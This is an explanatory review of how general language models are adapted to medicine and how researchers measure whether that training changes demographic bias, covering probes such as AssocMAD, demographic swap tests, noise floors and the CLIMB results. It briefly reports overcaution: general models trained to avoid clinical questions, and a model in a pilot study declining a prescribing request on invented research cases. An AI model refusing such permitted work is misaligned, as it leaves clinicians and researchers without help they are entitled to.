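# Medical fine-tuning of language models and demographic bias

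## How a general language model is adapted to medicine

Medical fine-tuning is the further training of a general-purpose language model on medical material, such as research papers, case reports, clinical notes or examination questions. A hospital that wants software to summarise discharge notes or suggest diagnoses can use either a general model or a fine-tuned one. Either could be fairer to patients of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Fine-tuning might replace loose popular associations with clinical knowledge, or it might strengthen any links between diagnoses and demographic groups in medical writing.

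A model is demographically biased, as the term is used here, if its associations or answers differ between demographic groups in ways that the clinical facts do not justify. For example, a model is biased if it advises a man with a rash to visit a clinic but tells a woman with the same rash to stay at home. Never linking ovarian cancer to male names would not count as bias.

*Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical reasons for hospitals to consider their own medical models. Using an outside company's model raises privacy concerns because patient records must leave the hospital's systems, and a hospital may want a model that fits local needs. Both reasons favour open models small enough to run on the hospital's own machines, and much of the research on bias is about such models.

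### Pretraining and chat training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The patient, a 54-year-old", a model might give "man" a probability of 0.3 and "woman" 0.2. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of general text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They do this by reducing the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "woman", the loss is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.92 at a probability of 0.4. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, and may follow one question with another.

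Chat training turns the raw model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example prompts with good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They usually release the result under a name with "Chat" or "Instruct" in it. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama 2 Chat 7B, for example, have the same seven-billion-weight architecture but are different models. Chat training also affects how a model handles medicine. Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) write in *Med42-v2* that developers often train general models to avoid clinical questions as a precaution. They designed their own medical training to undo that.

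Below, "base model" means the model from which a medical model was made, before any medical training. It may be a raw pretrained model, which is what many researchers mean by the term, or a chat model. "Medically adapted model" means the model after medical training.

### Routes to a medical model

The simplest method is continued pretraining, in which developers resume next-word training on a large body of raw medical text. Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023) did this in *MEDITRON-70B* with the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They collected about 5 million full papers and 16.1 million abstracts from the PubMed databases, along with some 46,000 clinical guidelines. They removed duplicates and stripped author lists, references, tables and figures from the papers. Of the resulting 48.1 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent came from guidelines and about 1 percent was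 general text, which they included so that the model would not lose what it had learned before. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 42.8 percent on medical question sets, compared with 38.6 percent for Llama-2-7B.

Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *BioMistral*, used the same approach on a smaller scale, with 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of open papers. They started from a chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. Training a chat model on raw text can undo some of its earlier chat training, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

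Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but developers usually count the loss only on the answer's tokens, so that it learns to produce answers and not prompts. These pairs are hard to get because privacy law prevents most developers from obtaining real clinical notes. To get around this for their model Asclepius, Kweon and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rewrite published case reports as 158,000 synthetic discharge summaries, then write an instruction and an answer for each. The instructions covered eight tasks, such as summarising a note or expanding its abbreviations.

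The researchers checked the realism of the notes using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. They tuned a model on real discharge summaries and used it to score other texts. The original case reports scored 71.7 and the rewritten versions 4.8, within the range of 2.2 to 5.2 for real hospital notes. These scores are good evidence that the rewritten versions resemble real notes in format and style, but they don't show whether the mix of patients resembles a hospital's, because the patients still come from published case reports.

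Preference training starts from two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Christophe and colleagues used a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), after supervised fine-tuning. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For each pair, the developers compute how much the probability of the better answer has risen relative to the reference, and subtract the same figure for the worse answer:

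m = log [p(better) / p_ref(better)] − log [p(worse) / p_ref(worse)]

The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap m widens, and a small β lets the model move further from the reference. The preference data for Med42-v2 were general rather than medical, with prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection on many topics, and judgements from AI systems. So a change in bias between Med42 and its base model need not come from medical text.

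Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Med42* (2024), the paper on the first model of that name, compares this full-parameter tuning with methods that need less memory, particularly low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices, B and A, alongside a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + (α/r)BA, where r, the rank, is the length of the thin matrices' shorter side and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only B and A. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 128 together hold about 1 million. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision, commonly four bits each.

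Saama AI Labs trained OpenBioLLM-8B this way, at rank 128 and on a single graphics processor, according to *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, where most open models appear. Removing the adapter restores the base model, which is also useful for studying bias.

Merging combines the weights of two finished models without any training. Labrak and colleagues had reason to try it because BioMistral averaged 50.3 percent on ten medical tests, with three worked examples in each prompt, slightly below the 51.2 percent of the Mistral model they had started from. The largest drop was on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, where accuracy fell from 72.2 to 37.6 percent. They merged BioMistral back into its base model with several methods. One of them, DARE, raised accuracy on PubMedQA to 70.0 percent and the average to 54.6 percent.

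DARE subtracts the base model's weights from the medical model's, sets a random share of the differences to zero, enlarges the rest to compensate, and adds them back to the base. The recipe for BioMistral DARE on Hugging Face keeps half of the differences, which doubles their size, and then gives them a weight of one half, which cancels the doubling. The merged model therefore has roughly half of BioMistral's changes at full size and Mistral's original values everywhere else, so any effect of the medical training on bias may also be weaker.

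Developers also combine continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning. *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (2024) reports that HuatuoGPT-II's developers rewrote their medical pretraining text as instructions and trained on it together with ordinary instruction data.

### Where the recurring models began

A handful of medical models turn up again and again in studies of bias. The table gives the starting point of each.

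| Medical model | Exact starting model | Raw or chat | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron 7B and 70B | Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B | Raw | PubMed papers and abstracts, clinical guidelines, 1% general text |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Chat | PubMed Central papers, then a merge with the starting model |
| Asclepius-Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | Raw | Synthetic discharge summaries, then instruction pairs about them |
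| OpenBioLLM-8B | Meta-Llama-3-8B | Raw | Unreleased medical instructions, then preference data (Nectar) |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Chat | Unreleased medical instructions and preference data |
| Med42-v2 8B and 70B | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, same sizes | Chat | Medical instructions with 26.5% general data, then general preference data |
| HuatuoGPT 72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
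| MedGemma-27B | A Gemma model; exact version unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Several of these entries are easy to get wrong. EPFL, the Swiss university that built Meditron, describes both Meditrons in its *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* as foundation models without instruction tuning. The fine-tuned versions in the paper were made separately for each benchmark. According to its Hugging Face card, Asclepius started from plain Llama2-7B and was trained on next-word prediction with the synthetic notes before the instruction pairs. The 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM started from a base model, while Hugging Face's *Llama3 OpenBioLLM 70B* lists the Instruct version as the starting point for the larger model. For Med42-v2, Christophe and colleagues list plain "Llama3-8B" in their overview table, but their description of the training specifies the Instruct versions.

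The entry for HuatuoGPT is based on *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, in which Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) tested the model. They report that it was built from Qwen2.5-72B but don't specify whether from the raw or the chat version.

A matched comparison tests an adapted model against the exact model it was trained from, under the same prompts and settings. Meditron and Llama 2 Chat were each trained from the base Llama 2 model, so comparing them is not a matched comparison. If they differ in bias, the cause may be Meditron's training on medical papers or Llama 2 Chat's chat training, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two effects.

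The problem affects *CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of clinical bias and a central source of evidence. *CLIMB* compares four medical models with general ones, but only BioMistral DARE with its true base model. It treats Llama 2 Chat as the base model of Meditron and Asclepius, and Llama 3 Instruct as that of OpenBioLLM-8B, although all three began from raw models, according to their developers' model cards. Ngo and colleagues also use a mismatched baseline, comparing medical models made from Llama 3 70B with the later Llama 3.3 70B.

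### Medical and general models in 2026

Specialised training improves accuracy less than might be expected. In 2024 Christophe and colleagues averaged scores over seven tests, most of them medical. With 8 billion weights, Med42 scored 67.3 and Llama 3 Instruct scored 64.4. With 70 billion, Med42 led Llama 3.1 Instruct by only 0.7 points, 81.2 to 80.5, and Meta's general 405-billion-weight model beat both with 82.6.

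By 2026 a strong general model could comfortably outscore a dedicated medical one. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models and ten physicians to decide whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. OpenAI's general model GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for individual physicians. Google's MedGemma-27B, the only medical model tested, was the least accurate of the five. But its accuracy was comparatively steady, dropping by at most 3.6 points when the researchers changed the patient's gender or the tone of the message. GPT-4o lost 10.1 points when the patient wrote in a more colourful tone. These results give hospitals some reason to doubt that a model labelled "medical" is more accurate, though they come from one test of one medical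 model, against general models that already had newer successors. They don't show how medical training affected MedGemma, because none of the four general models is known to be its base model.

### Unequal answers and stereotyped portrayal

One way bias can harm patients is through what Ngo and colleagues call allocational harm, which arises when a system distributes something of value unequally, such as a diagnosis or an appointment. In the triage test, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases whose text contained gender-relevant information and then swapped the patient's gender in the rest. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B, a general model, fell by more than 12 points, so some patients got different advice after a change that should not have mattered. The model also lost more than 12 points when only the tone changed, which suggests that much of the first drop came from general instability.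 The drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether men or women got worse advice.

Representational harm occurs when a system ties a group to a stereotype, whether or not anyone's care changes. Ngo and colleagues took social details from 958 French patient records, neutralised the wording that revealed gender, and had nine models place each patient on a seven-point scale from female to male, with "uncertain" in the middle. Most models linked the occupational category "workers" to men and "homemakers" to women, even though "uncertain" was always an option.

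Researchers disagree about how much harmful associations inside a model affect its medical answers. Ngo and colleagues think they can affect them, and give the example of a model that listed menstrual problems among the possible diagnoses for a patient recorded as male. They also acknowledge earlier researchers who argued that a model's associations are unrelated to its performance on real medical tasks. One example cannot settle the disagreement, so a hospital comparing two models would need to test both their associations and their answers.

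## How demographic bias is measured before and after adaptation

To find out whether medical training changed a model's bias, researchers give the same test to the base model and the medically adapted model and subtract one score from the other:

change in bias = score of the adapted model − score of its base model

A positive result means that bias grew during medical training, provided the two models differ only in that training and the score measures bias, but both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

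### What a matched comparison requires

To measure what medical training changed, researchers first need the exact base model it started from, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) worked out the rest of the procedure for measuring accuracy. They compared ten medical language models with their base models on medical questions. Because small changes of format can alter a model's answers, they usually tried 11 prompt formats with each of 10 sets of worked examples and kept the best of the 110 combinations for each model separately. Using a single prompt chosen to suit the medical model for both models made medical training look more useful than it was. With separately chosen prompts and three worked examples, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in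 26.7 percent of comparisons on clinical notes and significantly worse in 56.7 percent.

The researchers used a bootstrap to test whether the gap in accuracy was statistically significant. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap each time. They counted a gap as significant only if the middle 95 percent of the results excluded zero. The same method can test a change in bias by redrawing cases or names instead of questions.

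Searching for each model's best prompt is harder to justify for bias tests than for medical questions, where the best prompt is the one that produces the most correct answers. Many bias tests have no correct answers to count, and choosing each model's least biased prompt would hide bias. A reasonable substitute is to test the original and adapted models with the same set of prompt wordings and report how much the change in bias varies across them.

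Medical training can also teach a model the basic skill of answering questions. Jeong and colleagues point out that the two models with the largest gains on clinical notes when given no worked examples, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, started from a base model, Llama-2-70B. Bias scores can shift for the same reason. If a model rambles before training and gives definite advice afterwards, that change alone may explain why it shows larger differences between groups.

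A model's settings can change its ratings even when its weights stay the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 general models on cases about pain relief. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised its average pain rating by 0.35 to 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 10. On the same cases, no model's average rating for any group differed from its rating for White men by more than 0.17 points. Testing a base model and its medical version under different settings could therefore shift the ratings more than patients' demographics do.

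### Association probes

An association probe measures the link between a diagnosis and a group from the probabilities a model gives to words or names. AssocMAD, the probe in Zhang and colleagues' CLIMB benchmark, uses a single prompt, a diagnosis followed by "is related to the name:", and measures the probability of each of 40 first names as the continuation. Zhang and colleagues preferred names to labels such as "Black woman" because a model may respond differently when a prompt mentions race or sex explicitly.

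The list has the five most popular names for each of eight groups: girls and boys recorded as White, Black, Hispanic, or Asian and Pacific Islander. The names come from the City of New York's *popular baby names* (2018), so they may not be typical of adult patients. When a model's vocabulary splits a name into several tokens, the researchers multiply the tokens' probabilities.

The association s(d, g) between diagnosis d and group g is the average probability of that group's names after the prompt. If μ(d) is the mean of these associations over all G groups, then

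AssocMAD(d) = (1/G) × Σ |s(d, g) − μ(d)| / μ(d)

where the sum runs over the groups. The overall score is the average over diagnoses, which Zhang and colleagues take from ICD-10-CM, the catalogue of codes that American hospitals use. They leave out 3,116 codes that apply only to women and 529 that apply only to men. A model scores 0 if it gives every group the same average probability. With eight groups, the maximum is 1.75, for a model that gives all the probability to one group.

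Suppose there are four groups, and a model gives their names probabilities in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The mean is 2.5, and the groups differ from it by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Dividing these differences by the mean gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4.

Now suppose that the model has the same 4:3:2:1 preference after every diagnosis, and after prompts that mention no disease at all. It still scores 0.4, although it has learned nothing about who gets which disease. It simply finds some names likelier than others. Worse, a new link between a disease and a group can lower the score, as when medical training makes the fourth group's names four times as likely after one diagnosis:

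| Case | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link to any group | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| New link to group D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.23 |
| No link, divided by baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| New link, divided by baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |

Dividing each probability by the name's baseline (its probability after a neutral prompt) reveals the new link, and the bias score rises from 0 to 0.64. Without this correction, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.23, and the model seems to have become less biased.

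There is good evidence that such name preferences are real. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models favoured female names for female-only diagnoses and male names for male-only ones. Llama 2 Chat 7B was right for 99 percent of the male-only diagnoses and almost none of the female-only ones, so it favoured male names almost regardless of the disease. The researchers suggest that models with such uneven results may fail to recognise these diagnoses as sex-specific. That fits with a name preference, since a model that ignores the diagnosis has little besides the names on which to base its choice.

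Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found name preferences in sentences unrelated to illness. They asked five small general models to complete sentences about topics such as taxes and school reunions with one of two names, and collected 300,000 answers. All five models tended to choose female names and popular names. The researchers also report a preference for names associated with white people, but their statistical estimates are in the opposite direction for two of the five models. The order of the names had a larger effect than any of these preferences. The odds of choosing the name listed first were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the other.

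A model's vocabulary is another source of unequal treatment. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined how 12 tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, handle first names from Florida's voter register. Among 7,469 common names, 47.2 percent of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6 percent of those associated with Black people. A gap remained after they accounted for the names' frequency and length. They do not claim that splitting a name causes different behaviour, since names that are rarer in training data are also more likely to be split. But two names that look equivalent to a researcher may not be equivalent inputs to a model. Some of this problem should cancel out in a matched comparison if the models before and after adaptation use the same tokenizer.

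The baseline correction is older than AssocMAD. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, developed it for BERT, a Google model trained to fill in blanks. They had BERT fill the blank in "_ is a programmer" and noted the probability of "he". They then blanked out "programmer" too, and noted the probability of "he" with no occupation given. The association is the difference between the two logarithms:

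association = log p("he" given "programmer") − log p("he" with no occupation)

Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing the probabilities, as in the table. The researchers do the same for "she" and take the difference as the measure of bias. They applied this measure to word lists from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of unconscious associations. It detected significant associations in all five categories they tested, while an earlier method based on distances between BERT's internal representations detected none.

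For a model that continues text, the neutral prompt could be "The patient is related to the name:". Researchers could instead use each name's average log probability over all diagnoses as the baseline, which avoids relying on one neutral sentence. They need separate baselines for the base and adapted models with either method, because medical training may change how likely a model is to produce names in general.

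*An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) reports that correcting scores by dividing by a baseline probability worked very badly, because models gave rare words tiny, inaccurate baselines. This produced huge scores that outweighed the rest. Taking the natural logarithm reduces the problem, since a ratio of 1,000 becomes 6.9. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) uses the logarithmic form and multiplies the probabilities of a split word's pieces, so the method can also handle names that span several tokens. It would still be sensible to use common names and check each baseline.

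Even a corrected score does not reliably predict how a model will behave. Kurita and colleagues compared their measure with BERT's performance at identifying whom a pronoun refers to. When a text's topic leaned more male, a system built on BERT more often failed to link a female pronoun to anyone, but the correlation was only 0.21.

AssocMAD also doesn't measure the direction of a bias. Zhang and colleagues compute a version for sex alone, which reduces to |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the average probabilities of female and male names. A score of 0.2 means a 60–40 split in favor of either sex. If medical training turned a 60–40 preference for male names into a 60–40 preference for female names, the score would still be 0.2.

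### Demographic swap tests

In a demographic swap test, researchers change only the stated demographics in a patient's case and compare the model's answers. They may measure how often the answer changes (the flip rate) or whether the answers get worse.

Zhang and colleagues started from 199 hospital records of White men with neither Medicare nor Medicaid, the two main public insurance programmes in the US. They changed the patient's sex, ethnicity or insurance, replaced pronouns and titles where needed, and asked the model for a list of diagnoses. They then measured the change in recall, the share of the recorded diagnoses that the model found. Because the position of the demographic details can affect an answer, they ran each case twice, with the details before and after the clinical note, and averaged the two results.

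Changing the label on a real record from man to woman can produce an impossible patient. In 23.6 percent of these records, at least one diagnosis was specific to men, and a model is right to drop such a diagnosis for a woman. Zhang and colleagues therefore report those records separately. The remaining records may still contain clues that conflict with the new label, because body measurements and other details stayed the same.

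Measured bias also depends on how the prompt identifies the patient. A model trained to be careful about race may respond more cautiously to "a Black woman" than to a name. Young and Matthews tested both kinds of label, using two names per group, on six cases they had written. The two White men were named Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 12B's pain ratings for the other seven groups were on average 0.133 points higher than for Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than for Walsh. If Baker had been the only White man in the test, the effect of one name would have looked like a difference between groups.

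A swap test also cannot detect bias if the model's answer cannot vary. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, but they removed it from the main test because two of the four models repeated that number every time. Similarly, if a model finds almost no correct diagnoses, its recall cannot fall much further, which is called a floor effect.

### Stereotypes and real differences in disease

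An unbiased model should not treat every diagnosis in the same way. Ovarian cancer is the simple case. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is harder, because it occurs in all racial groups but is more common among Black Americans than White Americans. For comparison, suppose that infected insect bites are equally common in every group. The right result then depends on both the disease and the test:

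| Diagnosis | Association probe | Demographic swap test | Generated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Favours female names | Changing sex changes the answer, but changing race does not | Almost all women |
| Sarcoidosis | Leans towards Black names in line with real figures | Race matters little, and less as evidence builds up | Racial mix of real patients |
| Infected insect bite | No lean beyond the names' baseline | No change | Mix of the whole population |

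AssocMAD excludes sex-specific diagnoses such as ovarian cancer. It does not exclude diseases such as sarcoidosis, whose prevalence varies by ethnicity, so a model with perfectly accurate knowledge of sarcoidosis would score above zero. Zhang and colleagues left ethnicity for future work because they saw no way to list ethnicity-specific diagnoses without relying on weak evidence or stereotypes. A rise in AssocMAD after medical training could therefore reflect new stereotypes, more accurate knowledge of prevalence, or both. Researchers could distinguish these causes by comparing each association with real prevalence, but only for diseases with reliable data, which is why Cross-Care, an earlier benchmark, covers far fewer diagnoses.

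One way to measure bias is to ask a model to invent patients and compare their demographics with real figures. Zack and colleagues did this with GPT-4. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. They used ten prompts for each of 18 conditions and ran each prompt 100 times per model, which produced 36,000 patients. For each condition, they subtracted each group's published share of US patients from its share of the invented patients. For example, if 60 percent of a model's HIV patients were Black and the real figure was 40 percent, the difference would be 20 points. They counted a condition as misrepresented if any racial group was off by more than 20 points.

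By that standard, GPT-4 misrepresented race in 12 of the 18 conditions, or 67 percent, compared with 78 percent for o3-mini and 89 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In the typical condition, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points, DeepSeek-R1 by 31, and GPT-4 by 15. All three overstated it for sarcoidosis. The newer models did no better than GPT-4, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4's figures come from the earlier study and the researchers did not rerun it with their own prompts. All three are general models, so these results don't show how medical training affects bias. The same test would work well for comparing a medical model with its base model.

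A model's patient descriptions can have inaccurate demographic shares even when its information about who gets a disease is accurate. If 60 percent of patients with a condition are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will describe a woman every time. Docking and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the models consistently overrepresented whichever sex was more common among real patients. A small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group but included no figures.

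Prevalence, the share of a group that has a disease, is easy to confuse with the figure this test uses, which is the share of patients who belong to the group. Suppose a disease is three times as common in a group that makes up 10 percent of the population as in everyone else. The group then accounts for only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent, of patients. A model that learns "three times as common" and draws most of its invented patients from that group overstates the group's share of patients, even though the statement it learned is true.

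Matching real prevalence is also different from treating patients equally. A model could generate fictional patients in the right demographic proportions and still recommend weaker painkillers for Black patients with broken legs. Another model could recommend the same treatment for everyone but generate equal numbers of sarcoidosis patients from every group, which doesn't match the disease's real prevalence.

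The two goals conflict most in diagnosis, where prevalence is relevant information. Suppose one patient has a 1 percent chance of sarcoidosis, based on symptoms and group prevalence, and another has a 3 percent chance. After a finding that is ten times as likely in people with the disease, their chances rise to 9 and 24 percent, and a doctor might reasonably investigate the second patient sooner. After a finding that is a thousand times as likely, their chances rise to 91 and 97 percent, and the doctor has little reason to treat them differently. Swap tests are therefore easiest to interpret when the case already contains strong evidence, or when the decision concerns treatment rather than diagnosis.

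### Separating bias from noise

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. In a swap test, some answers will change for this reason alone. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *Instability Floors*. They built FairMedAgent, a program that takes a model through a patient's care from triage to discharge, and ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything between runs.

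Their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its decision in 8.7 percent of comparisons between two runs. They call this rate the instability floor. It ranged from 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest. Sixteen cases are too few to estimate the rate for each decision precisely, but these rates are large enough to matter in any swap test.

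A flip rate hides small biases surprisingly well. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability p for one patient and q for an otherwise identical patient from another group. The two answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). With no change of patient, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which are the two instability floors. A little algebra gives

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

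If p is 30 percent and q is 40 percent, the floors are 42 and 48 percent, and the expected flip rate is 46 percent. A ten-point difference in treatment thus puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate near the floor is not evidence of fairness.

The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, about 28 of 100 pairs would have an opioid for the second patient only, and 18 for the first patient only. McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether such a split is more uneven than chance would explain. It can miss biases that run in opposite directions in different cases and cancel out.

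The researchers recommend a procedure in four steps:

1. Run every version of each case several times, mixing the versions in random order.
2. Report the flip rate for each type of decision separately.
3. Show it beside the floors for both versions, and test the direction of the changes.
4. State the sampling settings, and test the model with the settings that the hospital will use.

Medical training may change a model's floor, the rate at which its answers flip for reasons unrelated to demographics, so a matched comparison needs to measure the floor for both the base model and the adapted model. If the floor rises from 5 to 15 percent and demographics have no effect on either version, the flip rate will triple without any new bias.

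Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, removes much of the randomness. It eliminated the noise floor for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on an outside company's servers still changed its decision in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Using a temperature of zero also changes what the test measures. If a demographic label moves the probability of an action from 49 to 51 percent, a model at temperature zero may switch its answer every time, while a hospital using ordinary sampling would see almost no difference.

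Prompt wording can distort a comparison in less obvious ways. In a small pilot by the same researchers, the model declined a prescribing request for the reference patient, so they sent it again with a note that the cases were invented. The other patients' prompts had no such note, so the researchers could not interpret two apparent demographic effects on prescribing and discarded them.

AssocMAD avoids the randomness of sampled answers because researchers read the model's probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues also argue that they need no significance test for the choice of diagnoses because they score the whole catalogue. But 40 names is a small sample, and the number of names affects the comparison between models. Asclepius looks less biased than Llama 2 Chat 7B with five names per group, but more biased with one or two. The study also used only one prompt, so it didn't measure how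 much a different wording would change the scores.

Testing many groups, models and questions produces false positives. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between White men and other groups, and 25 had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests in the whole study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction that counted only the tests within a single model and setting. In all six, the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often. A researcher who tested only one of those models could easily have reported such a difference as a firm finding.

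A study can fail to find a difference without showing that there is none. Using 50 cases that a clinical expert wrote for an earlier study, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. The evidence was weaker for opioids, where they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points on their own six cases.

Measuring the effect of medical training takes even more data, because the effect is a difference between two uncertain scores. If each model's score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the change has a standard error of 2.8 points. Testing both models on the same cases and names can reduce the error in the change if the models tend to get the same cases wrong.

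## Links between diagnoses and demographic groups in base and adapted models

CLIMB was the first broad test of whether medical training changes a model's associations. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran its AssocMAD probe on nine general and four medical models from the Llama and Mistral families. The ICD-10-CM catalogue lists 94,739 diagnoses at its finest level, and about 91,000 remained after the researchers excluded those specific to one sex. They expected an unbiased model to score close to zero on these.

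None of the 13 models gave every group's names the same probability. The researchers scored each model at five levels of the diagnosis catalogue, from about twenty broad chapters down to single codes, and averaged the five scores. The averages ran from 0.20 to 0.97, which means the probability of a group's names typically differed from the mean by 20 to 97 percent, depending on the model. The table lists each medical model below the general model it was compared with. Asclepius and Meditron share the same general model.

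| Model | Chapters | Single codes | Average of five levels | Sex only | Ethnicity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
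| Asclepius 7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM scored higher than their general counterparts, while Asclepius and Meditron scored lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that incorrect associations in medical text may explain the higher scores, but they did not examine the text. OpenBioLLM's developers have not released the text they trained it on.

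General models differ from one another by similar amounts. Average AssocMAD was 0.29, 0.20 and 0.41 for three successive versions of Mistral Instruct 7B. For Llama 2 Chat, it was 0.77 with 7 billion weights, 0.97 with 13 billion and 0.45 with 70 billion. AssocMAD can evidently differ by half a point between models without medical training, so a difference between a medical model and a general one is weak evidence of an effect of medical training unless the two are closely matched.

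### One matched pair and three mismatched ones

Only the comparison of BioMistral DARE with Mistral is matched. BioMistral DARE's average of 0.32 is about 10% higher than Mistral's 0.29. CLIMB repeats the test with one, two, three and four names per group instead of five, and the gap is always 0.02 or 0.03. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate lists, because each longer list of names contains the shorter ones. The DARE merge may also have diluted the effect of the medical training, and CLIMB does not test the unmerged BioMistral.

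OpenBioLLM's gap is much larger, at 0.19, and it stayed at 0.17 or above with fewer names. But OpenBioLLM-8B started from the raw Llama 3 model, so the gap could also arise if Meta's chat training lowered Llama 3 Instruct's score.

The comparisons of Asclepius and Meditron with Llama 2 Chat have the same weakness. Asclepius also loses its advantage over Llama 2 Chat when the lists of names are short, scoring 0.77 against 0.55 with two names per group and 0.97 against 0.76 with one. Zhang and colleagues write that their main observations held for every number of names, but that is not true for Asclepius and Llama 2 Chat.

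The difference between Meditron's score of 0.20 and Llama 2 Chat's 0.77 is the largest of the four. Medical training could have improved Meditron's score, but it is equally possible that chat training worsened Llama 2 Chat's. If raw Llama-2-7B also scores 0.20, then Meditron's training on 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines did not change the score.

Comparing Asclepius and Meditron is more informative, because they share a starting point. Asclepius scores 0.67 and Meditron 0.20, a gap of 0.47. Whatever their base model scored, at least one of the two kinds of training must have moved the score by at least half that gap, or about 0.24, which is eight times the change in BioMistral. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Asclepius did worse because the case reports it was trained on mention patients' demographics next to their diagnoses. That is plausible, but Asclepius, unlike Meditron,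 was also trained to follow instructions.

### Diagnoses that only one sex can have

Zhang and colleagues scored the sex-specific diagnoses separately, counting a model as correct if it favoured names of the right sex. Asclepius was correct on 0 percent of the female-only diagnoses and 100 percent of the male-only ones. Llama 2 Chat 7B scored almost the same (0 and 99 percent).

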